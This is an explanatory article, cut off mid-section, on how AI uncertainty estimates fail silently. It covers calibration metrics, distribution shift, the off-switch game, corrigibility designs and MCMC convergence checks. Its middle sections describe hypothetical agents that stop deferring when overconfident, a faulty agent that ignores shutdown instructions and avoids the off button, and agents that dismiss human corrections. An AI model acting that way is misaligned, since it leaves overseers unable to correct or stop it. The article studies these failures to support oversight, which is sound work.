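# Detecting when an AI system's own uncertainty estimates have silently failed

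## What an uncertainty estimate claims and how it can fail unnoticed

An uncertainty estimate is anything an AI system reports about how likely it is to be wrong, such as a probability beside a diagnosis, a range around a temperature forecast, or a chatbot's remark that it is fairly sure. People use these estimates to decide when to trust an answer and when to check it. Automated systems use them to decide when to act, stop or ask for help. Uncertainty quantification, the field that studies how to produce these estimates, aims to build systems that "know what they don't know", according to Rudner and Toner (2024) in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

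An uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong, often with no sign of it in the system's behaviour. Conventional software often stops with an error message when it gets input of the wrong type, but machine learning systems "tend to fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly*. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats, given a photograph of a fox, returns "dog" or "cat" with a probability, in the same format as always. A diagnostic is a measurement that should show whether an estimate can be trusted. A silent failure occurs when the estimate is wrong and none of the diagnostics that run without the true answer flags the error.

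### The forms an estimate takes

Class probabilities are the most familiar form of uncertainty estimate. A classifier assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list, and the probabilities sum to one. Rudner and Toner's example is a system that looks for disease in retinal scans. An output of 80% means that eight in ten scans with that score should turn out to be diseased. The raw scores may not be this reliable. Developers train the network for accurate outputs, so a score of 99.9% is not necessarily safer than a score of 95%. Such a classifier also cannot answer "none of the above". If there is a squashed insect on an envelope, a zip-code reader still has to divide the full 100% among the ten digits.

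An uncertainty estimate for a number, such as tomorrow's high temperature, is usually an interval from l to u at a stated level. Giving a 95% interval means claiming that P(l ≤ y ≤ u) = 0.95, where y is the true value. Coverage is how often the intervals contain the true value. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has 100% coverage but is uninformative. Conformal prediction mathematically guarantees coverage if the data it is applied to come from the same process as the data used to calibrate it. Rudner and Toner note that this condition often fails, and that the failure is often impossible to detect.

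Bayesian methods report a posterior, which is the set of probabilities they assign to their hypotheses after seeing the data. Bayes' rule defines it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H), the prior, is the probability of hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. Valdenegro-Toro works through a COVID-19 test that gives the right result 80% of the time, in a population where one person in a thousand has the virus. Among 100,000 people, 100 have it and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 99,900, 19,980 test positive by mistake. Only 80 of the 20,060 people who test positive, or 0.4%, are therefore infected. A posterior gives the right odds on the condition that the truth is among the hypotheses and the prior suits the population.

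For a neural network, each hypothesis is a setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners approximate it and lose the guarantee that comes with exact Bayesian inference.

A simpler method is an ensemble, in which developers train several models separately and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They expect the models to agree on inputs like those in the training data and think they may disagree on others. But nothing guarantees this, and if all the models give the same wrong answer, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

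Language models can also state their confidence in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this verbalized confidence ("I am 80% sure") from the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text it generates and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these signals can be sound when another is not, and users see only the text.

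### Scoring an estimate against the truth

The standard scores all need labels, a label being the correct answer for an input, known to whoever is checking. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin B between the share of right answers, acc(B), and the average confidence, conf(B), and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

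ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Discrimination is whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

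The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that the score reflects calibration and discrimination together.

A model can easily do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. For example, a retinal classifier that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall in one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because answers with equal confidence can't be ranked. The confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which scans to look at again.

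Suppose that of every 1,000 scans, 900 are sharp and 100 are blurry, and the classifier gets 891 of the sharp ones and 59 of the blurry ones right. A second classifier gives the same answers but reports 99% confidence on the sharp scans and 59% on the blurry ones. Both are then used at a clinic with an old camera, where 725 of every 1,000 scans are blurry. Their accuracy on each type of scan stays the same, but their overall accuracy falls to 70%.

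| | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat classifier, first clinic | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
| Graded classifier, first clinic | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.88 | 0.0331 |
| Flat classifier, second clinic | 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.2725 |
| Graded classifier, second clinic | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.1781 |

Only the first column is visible without labels. The flat classifier still outputs 95% for every scan, and finding out that three answers in ten are now wrong requires the correct diagnoses. The graded classifier's average confidence visibly drops to 70%. Its advantage depends on blurry scans being just as hard at the second clinic as at the first. If the old camera also leaves a streak that looks like disease, the 59% is wrong too, and the output doesn't show that either.

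A classifier can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If each of the graded classifier's confidences were 39 points lower, at 60% and 20%, its AUROC at the first clinic would still be 0.88, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Its ECE would rise from zero to 0.39.

A classifier can also have a low ECE when its confidence is wrong on particular cases. The flat classifier at the first clinic is underconfident by 4 points on the 900 sharp scans and overconfident by 36 points on the 100 blurry ones, so the two errors cancel. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves a stronger result, that one or a few confident mistakes can leave ECE below 1/N while the risk, on that paper's measure, has no upper limit. The Brier score is less likely to mislead. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the base unpredictability of the outcome,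 minus a credit for telling cases apart, plus a penalty for miscalibration. For the flat classifier at the second clinic, that is 0.21 − 0 + 0.0625.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give exact definitions in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Here, x is the input and y is the correct answer.

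In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y | x) between inputs and correct answers does not. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on data from San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. The right way to drive on snow has not changed, but the training data had no snow. The old camera at the second clinic is another example.

In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, p(y), change, but the kinds of input that come with each answer stay the same. Flu is more common in winter, for example, but a winter case has the same symptoms as a summer one. If an outbreak raises the infection rate in the COVID-19 test example from one in a thousand to one in ten, then 8,000 of 26,000 positive results are genuine. A positive result now means a 31% chance of infection, but a device with the old prior built in would still report 0.4%.

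In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x), changes while the input distribution, p(x), stays the same, so a check on inputs alone cannot detect it. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names: the same picture of a drink can need a different label in different parts of the United States. In medicine, new treatment guidelines can change which outcome follows from the same symptoms.

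Real changes mix these cases, and telling them apart requires assumptions. Dolin and colleagues point out that a test for covariate shift relies on the assumption that p(y | x) is stable, which in practice is usually impossible to verify without a separate test. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions move constantly and that the change is often benign, so detecting new data does not show that an uncertainty estimate is wrong.

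### What the estimate leaves out

Textbooks divide uncertainty by source. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, repeated ruler measurements of a table differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make any single measurement less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. For example, a model trained on pictures of 100 dogs and one cat does badly on cats, and training it on more pictures of cats fixes that.

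More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, however. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two types of input. All the training examples are of type 0, where the answers are fair coin flips. For type 1, a fixed hidden bit determines the answer, so a system that has seen only type 0 examples has even odds of predicting it correctly. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a single type 1 example would remove it, but no number of type 0 examples would reduce it. Young also proves that under some training regimes the members of an ensemble converge on full agreement while this uncertainty remains unchanged.

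A model is misspecified when the true process is not among the hypotheses it can express. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting error is aleatoric or epistemic. *Position* (2025), a critique of the usual definitions, observes that the answer depends on the definition and the class of models. The reported uncertainty may not include this error at all, which matters more for trust than how the error is classified.

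Suppose the first 10 mm of the ruler have worn off, so that every reading is 10 mm too long, with ordinary scatter of about 1 mm. With 10,000 readings, a model that assumes the errors average to zero will give a 95% interval of ±0.02 mm for the table's length. The true length is 10 mm away, about 500 times the interval's half-width. The readings scatter around their average exactly as the model predicts, so a check of the fit reveals no problem.

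### Two events together

The worn ruler is a silent failure as Gianni (2026) uses the term in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*, a study of X-ray reconstructions of regions that the rays barely reach. A failure is silent when the truth falls outside the reported interval and no diagnostic flags the error. Gianni distinguishes this from honest uncertainty, where the evidence is thin and the interval is suitably wide. The failure would not be silent if half the readings came from the worn ruler and half from a good one. The estimate would still be wrong, but anyone who plotted the readings would see two clusters 10 mm apart and know there was a problem.

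In classification, "silent failure" often means any wrong answer given with high confidence, as it does in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023). In one of the paper's cases, a classifier confidently called some malignant skin lesions benign. The lesions came from a hospital outside the training data and were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions it had trained on, much like the benign ones. As the paper notes, even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce many such errors, so one confident mistake is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. An accurate 95% allows for 50 errors in 1,000 answers. The flat classifier makes 50 at the first clinic, where its estimate is sound, and 300 at the second, where it is not.

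An uncertainty estimate can go wrong in three places. The computation can fail, for instance when an approximation is narrower than the posterior that Bayes' rule defines. The model can be wrong, as with the assumption that ruler errors average out. The training data can also fail to match the conditions of use, as at the second clinic. A check on one of these can pass while another is broken. For example, the arithmetic that gives ±0.02 mm for the worn ruler is correct, but the assumption that its errors average out is not.

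Two parties need to know when an uncertainty estimate has failed. One is the overseer, the person, team or separate system that decides whether to rely on the AI system. An overseer can in principle get labels, but Dolin and colleagues describe them as often late, costly or unavailable once a medical system is in use. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

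The agent itself also relies on its uncertainty estimate when it chooses between acting, asking and stopping. In the off-switch game, a simple model of whether a machine will let a human switch it off, the machine's willingness to defer depends on that estimate. The agent is often less able than an overseer to notice a fault in it. If the agent measures with a worn ruler that is missing 10 mm, an overseer with a second ruler can find the error in one measurement, while another 10,000 readings with the worn ruler would only narrow the agent's interval around the wrong length.

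## Why an agent's deference depends on its uncertainty being sound

Suppose an AI assistant has found a cheap, non-refundable flight for a traveller. It can book the ticket immediately or show it to her first. A deferential agent is an AI system that leaves a decision like this to a human when it is uncertain enough about what the human wants. It doesn't need a separate rule telling it to ask, because it decides whether to ask based on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If that estimate is too low, the agent books the ticket without giving the traveller a chance to object.

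### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a small model with one human and one agent. The agent has a plan whose value to the human is U. The human has a good idea of U, while the agent has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possible value. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan right away, which yields U.
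- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The agent's goal is the human's benefit, so the two share these payoffs. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. Waiting then yields E[π(U)U], where E is the average over the agent's belief. An agent that doesn't wait does best by acting if E[U] is positive and switching off if it is negative, which yields max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

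Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the plan exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting therefore replaces every negative value of U with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative in this case, for the same reason that free information never hurts a decision-maker. They also prove that Δ is above zero whenever the agent gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

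Real people make mistakes, and some make a lot of them. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. To model a fallible human, the paper uses

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β sets how noisy the human is. At β = 1 she blocks a plan worth +1 about 27% of the time, and a plan worth +5 less than 1% of the time. Asking now has a price, since she may veto a good plan. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper splits the incentive into two parts:

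Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the plan's value. A correction is any case where she overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first part is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random.

Suppose the agent expects the flight to be worth 1, and β = 1. The table compares a narrow belief with a wide one.

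| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan does harm, on this belief | 2% | 31% |
| Δ with a human who never errs | +0.004 | +0.40 |
| Benefit of the human's knowledge, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Loss if she overruled at random, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Δ, β = 1 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| What the agent does, β = 1 | Books without asking | Waits |

The agent switches from acting to waiting when the standard deviation of its belief reaches about 1.4. Suppose the wide belief is accurate, but a fault in the agent's model has given it the narrow one. The agent books the ticket, and about three in ten such bookings leave the traveller worse off. The agent cannot detect this from its own estimates, because they imply that asking would have been a waste.

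Designers can't solve this by making every agent extremely unsure, because underconfident agents are not much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent produced the most value when the spread of its belief matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Its value fell as its uncertainty increased beyond that point, and fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Since overconfident agents are hard to correct, the design needs the uncertainty to be about right.

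Deference also depends on the cost of asking. With the narrow belief, deferring to a perfect human is worth only 0.004, so even a small cost would stop the agent from deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that, in the limiting case, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, if messages have a cost.

Playing more than one round also changes the result. In a one-round game, an agent that switches off gives up only the current plan, but switching off in the first of 100 rounds also gives up 99 later chances to be useful. If the human says "stop" to the first flight it proposes, the agent may do better, by its own estimate, to stay on and propose another. Giving the human a third reply, "not this one, but stay on", removes this conflict between deferring and staying useful. Longer plans are also harder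 for a human to judge, which in effect raises β.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) found that when an agent and a human know different things, even an agent assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn the human's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source of the same information could disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls deference "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

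### How the belief becomes too narrow

An agent's belief should narrow as it learns. But Bayesian learning only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. If all of them are wrong, a problem called misspecification, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the probability.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this in an agent that learns preferences from orders. In each round of their simulations, the human orders one of ten actions. The agent sees each action's features, such as a ticket's price and duration, and assumes the action's value is a weighted sum of them. It estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value, which may not be the one the human ordered.

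An agent that models the right features of a human's preferences does better than one that obeys blindly, because it averages out the human's mistakes. But if its model is missing some of those features, it obeys less than it should, and the human can end up worse off than with blind obedience. Suppose one ticket is the cheapest and fastest, another is the most expensive and slowest, and a traveller orders the one in between because it is the only one without an overnight connection. No weighting of price and duration ranks that ticket first, so an agent that knows only those two features has no hypothesis that explains her order. It treats the order as a mistake and books a different ticket.

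Errors of this kind can undermine an agent's deference even when its belief about U stays wide. An agent that keeps blaming human error for orders it can't explain will conclude that the human is unreliable. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 2, raising the agent's estimate of β from 1 to 5 changes Δ from +0.21 to −0.26. The agent then stops asking the traveller because its own model is missing a feature.

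Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, instead put the error in the formula that turns preferences into rewards. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, the human knows the reward and the agent has to infer it from her behaviour. In Carey's scenario, a hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 − 52θ, so the risky action is slightly better if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. Nine agents in ten have the correct formula, but the tenth has a sign error and computes the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ.

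The faulty agent expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action and takes it whatever the human says. In one game in twenty, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This averages to a loss of 2.5 per game across all games. The human can gain at most 2 in any game, so the human's average payoff is negative under any human policy. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty agent treats it as evidence about θ, and under the agent's formula switching off is never better than carrying on for any value of θ.

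This agent has the correct prior over θ. It is wrong about something it treats as certain, so a check on how well it estimates θ would not necessarily find the fault.

Carey then tried patching the agent with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown instructions. The human can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else, which yields 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent avoids the state in which the button works if it can. Another patch, a large reward for shutting down, makes the sound agents switch themselves off as well. A third sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing once it reached the button. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

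A sign error is a bug, and any method fails if somebody implements it wrongly. But Carey argues that people want an off switch precisely for the case where the other assurances have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward formula both being free of serious errors. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it.

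### Picking the best-looking option

An agent's estimate for the plan it chooses can also be too optimistic, even when its hypotheses are fine and each estimate is right on average, because it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose an agent looks at 100 flights that all have a true value of 0, and estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 2.5. A 95% interval around that estimate extends 1.96 to either side, so it misses the true value whenever the highest estimate is above 1.96. The probability that all 100 estimates stay below 1.96 is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the interval misses about 92% of the time. For a flight drawn at random, the interval would contain the true value 95% of the time.

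James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a survey of methods for putting error bars on a model's outputs, lists correcting for the curse as one use of these error bars inside an AI system.

The curse can stop an agent from deferring. An agent that doesn't correct the winning estimate has a belief with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. With β = 1, its Δ is about −0.18, so it books a worthless flight without asking. The correct mean is 0, and at that mean waiting is never worse than acting in this model, however noisy the human is.

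A correct prior removes the effect. Suppose instead that the flights' true values and the estimation errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in the estimates is then error, so the agent halves each estimate by Bayes' rule. The highest of 100 estimates is about 3.5, which the agent reduces to about 1.8, and that is what flights picked this way are worth on average. The agent needs no further correction for having picked the highest estimate, because the posterior already accounts for all the information in the estimates, including which one is highest.

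If the prior is wrong, some of the curse comes back. Suppose all the flights are worth 0, as in the first example, but the agent's prior has their values varying with a standard deviation of 3. The agent then shrinks each estimate by only a tenth. The flight it picks still looks worth about 2.3, and the 95% interval for that flight misses the true value about 86% of the time.

Another possible remedy is to average the scores from an ensemble of reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people will like an output. Averaging helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. For example, five reward models might each have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the highest-scoring of 100 worthless options looks worth about 1.1, compared with 2.5 under a single model.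 If the models share half of their error variance, that option looks worth about 1.9, and adding more models can't reduce this below about 1.8.

Error that all five models share doesn't show up as disagreement between their scores. An overseer who used the spread of the scores to estimate the error of their average would get about 0.32, when it is really about 0.77. Using the lowest score is more cautious, but if all five models overrate an option, the lowest score will also be too high.

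Models with the same architecture and training data may well make the same errors. The review article tentatively rates ensembles as the best of the methods it compares, though the comparisons use toy problems. It notes that architecture strongly affects how models generalize, and suggests mixing architectures within an ensemble. It also predicts that a search for high-scoring outputs can find inputs for which both the score and the uncertainty estimate are wrong, and it leaves measuring how easily this happens to future work.

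### Tests an agent can run on itself

Since a misspecified agent can be confident and wrong, some researchers have looked for signs of misspecification that the agent could detect in the human's behaviour. The agent would check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the human does, much as statisticians do with posterior predictive checks.

Milli and colleagues built such a test for an agent that uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, those weights make the ordered action the best one, if any weights can. An agent with the right features should therefore follow nearly every first order.

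The agent obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it also fits weights as if that order were the only one it had seen, and records whether those weights would have picked the same action. If the share of matches is close to 1, the agent starts acting on its own estimates. If the share falls below a set threshold, the agent concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test helped agents with missing features and did not hurt agents with the right ones.

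The test works because, when the options are plotted by their features, an action can be the best under some weighting of those features only if it is a corner of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the options. An agent that tracks one feature can therefore explain an order only for the option with the most or the least of it. With ten options, an order for any of the other eight would reveal the failure.

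By the same geometry, ten randomly placed options described by nine features are all corners. In the paper's standard set-up, with ten actions and ten features, an agent that lacks just one feature can therefore explain any first order, and it gets a perfect score. The test can't catch such an agent, even if the missing feature is the overnight connection, though it is good at catching one that is missing most of what matters.

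Carey found a different gap. Suppose the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the agent always performs the bad version. The human always orders the good version, but the agent records the merged action each time and predicts it perfectly. The agent therefore passes the test for misspecification and keeps doing the bad version indefinitely. If the good version is shutting down, the agent will ignore every shutdown instruction.

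Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a graded measure that they call situational confidence. Their robot assumes that the human is more likely to give inputs that cost little on her own preferences:

P(u | θ, c) ∝ exp(−c × C_θ(u))

Here u is what the human does, such as guiding the robot's arm along a path, and C_θ(u) is the cost of that input if her preferences have weights θ. The parameter c measures how closely she appears to follow those preferences. She acts at random when c = 0 and follows them almost perfectly when c is high, whereas a higher β in the off-switch game means the human acts more randomly.

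Most earlier methods fix c in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with θ, using Bayes' rule:

new belief(θ, c) ∝ P(u | θ, c) × old belief(θ, c)

If one of the robot's hypotheses fits, the robot assigns most of the probability to that θ with a high c. If none fits, the most probable c is low for every θ, and the robot raises a flag when all of these values are below a threshold. The vectors θ all have the same length, because otherwise doubling θ and halving c would give identical predictions and the size of c would be arbitrary.

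In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, which none of the hypotheses covered, confidence was low for every hypothesis, as intended.

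Then the researchers changed the starting position, so that some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. For those demonstrations, the robot became highly confident that people cared about the laptop, which is a silent failure. Other people started from the same position but took paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low for those. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the robot was less confident than in the laptop task, but it still leaned towards inferring that people cared about the laptop.

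The method can also raise doubts about a sound model. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The best path under the robot's formula goes straight down and then along the tabletop, so the robot couldn't clearly identify the right weights from a single natural demonstration. It found them when given all 12 demonstrations.

For physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm during a task, the robot needs an answer quickly and uses a shortcut:

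c = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features in the robot's model. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the weight on human effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so the denominator is small and c is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, c is low, and the person was probably correcting something else.

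With 12 new participants, c was significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew about. Another study with 12 participants compared a robot that learned less from pushes with a low c against one that treated every push as meaningful. The first robot ended up closer to the intended behaviour when people corrected a feature outside the robot's hypotheses, but the two did not differ significantly when people corrected a feature the robot knew about.

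The measure works in these tests, but its effect on deference depends on what the robot does when c is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person could stop and ask for clarification. For a robot that receives occasional corrections, they suggest it may be appropriate to dismiss the ones it can't explain and carry on, which keeps it from learning the wrong thing from a push. But an agent that treated an off switch the same way would ignore the human when its model of her is worst.

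The main limitation Bobu and colleagues acknowledge is that a person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses while her current input still fits one of them fairly well, so the robot mistakes misspecification for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses becomes more expressive. The only remedy they see is much more human input, because each input may fit some hypothesis even when no single hypothesis fits them all. Their experiments covered only movement tasks with a handful of features.

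### Designs that ask less of the belief

One response to misspecification is to give the agent more hypotheses. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that agents with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than agents with exactly the right ones, and still eventually gained the full benefit of autonomy. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

This is good advice, but it weakens the self-tests. An agent with more features can explain more orders, including orders given for reasons it still has no feature for. It stays uncertain for longer, but when it does become confident, its checks are less likely to detect a problem. Carey adds that Bayesian reasoning over everything that could matter is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations that can have errors of their own.

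An agent could also keep several priors and act alone only when all of them favour acting. In the flight example, an agent that held both the narrow and wide beliefs would get −0.23 from the first and +0.21 from the second, and would wait. This protects against a prior that is too narrow, as long as the set includes a wider one. It doesn't protect against Carey's sign error unless somebody also included the correct formula.

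Benavoli and colleagues come close to this idea but don't adopt it. They consider a human who can't tell two options apart, and they give the agent a set of possible payoffs for deferring to her, but their main simulation uses single priors. In 1,000 runs, an agent learned a simulated human's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. An agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Agents that used one of three approximations to the full posterior did defer, and which approximation they used made little difference.

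That is decent evidence that a rough uncertainty estimate is better than none. It is less informative about a wrong estimate, because the underlying model assumes the human and the agent share a prior. Benavoli and colleagues say this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications, and they leave open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring.

Other designs don't make deference depend on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The agent has five scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. On the first, it gets +1 for waiting and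 −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and this score is weighted heavily enough that the difference outweighs any combined gain from the other four.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game such an agent always waits when waiting is available, however confident it is about the task and however unreliable the human is. The narrow belief that removed deference in the flight example would make no difference here. The drawback is that the agent asks about every plan, good or bad. Present-day agents typically use deferral rules under which they ask only when confidence is low, which avoids the constant asking but depends on the confidence being right.

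The guarantee also relies on the human to judge when to switch the agent off. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the formal conditions for accepting shutdown and still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever its plan has a lower expected value than shutdown.

A real system would have to learn the five scores, and the learned scores would contain errors. For this case, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times (ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible and ε₂ is the largest error in its learned total score. ε₂ covers every possible history of the game, including histories unlike any in the training data, so a small average error on familiar cases does not show that ε₂ is small.

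## Checking whether the posterior was computed correctly

An agent that uses its own belief to decide whether to ask needs that belief to be the posterior defined by Bayes' rule. In practice it gets an approximation, because the rule's denominator, P(E), is hard to compute. The numerator, the prior times the likelihood, is easy to compute for any one hypothesis, but P(E) is the sum of that product over all hypotheses. A model with ten unknown quantities, or parameters, each with 100 possible values, has 100¹⁰ combinations, which is far too many to add up.

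Statisticians get around this in two ways. Sampling methods produce a long list of parameter values, called draws, in which values from each region should appear in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Fitting methods adjust a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve, until it resembles the posterior. Both need only the top of the fraction, and both nearly always return a result. If a sampler never reaches one of two plausible regions, or a fitted curve is too thin, the resulting interval is too narrow but looks no different from a correct one.

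### Checks on sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard sampling method, moves through the possible parameter values in random steps, each of which depends only on the current position. The stepping rules ensure that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that these rules guarantee very little about any finite run.

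The usual check is to start several chains in different places and see whether they end up agreeing. R-hat (written R̂) compares the spread of all the draws together with the spread inside single chains. For chains of N draws each:

R̂ = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W )

W is the average variance within a chain, and B is N times the variance of the chains' averages. If the chains cover the same region, B/N is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. The software first cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a chain that is still drifting also raises R̂.

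For decades the usual limit for R̂ was 1.1, but R̂ is only about 1.1 even when one of four chains settles a full standard deviation away from the other three. Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations in the same example. *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, the guide to warnings from Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling, gives the same limit and recommends at least four chains. It allows 1.1 for rough work early in a project.

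The older formula also missed some failures no matter what limit was set. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains 1,000 times, with one chain deliberately wrong. In one test, the bad chain had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never reached the tails. In another, the target distribution had such heavy tails that its variance was infinite, and the bad chain was shifted two units to the right. The old R̂ stayed well under 1.1 every time. The newer version replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws, converted to a bell-curve scale, which limits the effect of heavy tails. It then repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which detects differences in spread, and reports the larger of the two results.

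Agreement between chains isn't enough if they have produced too little information. Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 of them are usually worth fewer than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) estimates how many:

ESS = (number of draws) / (1 + 2 × Σ ρₜ)

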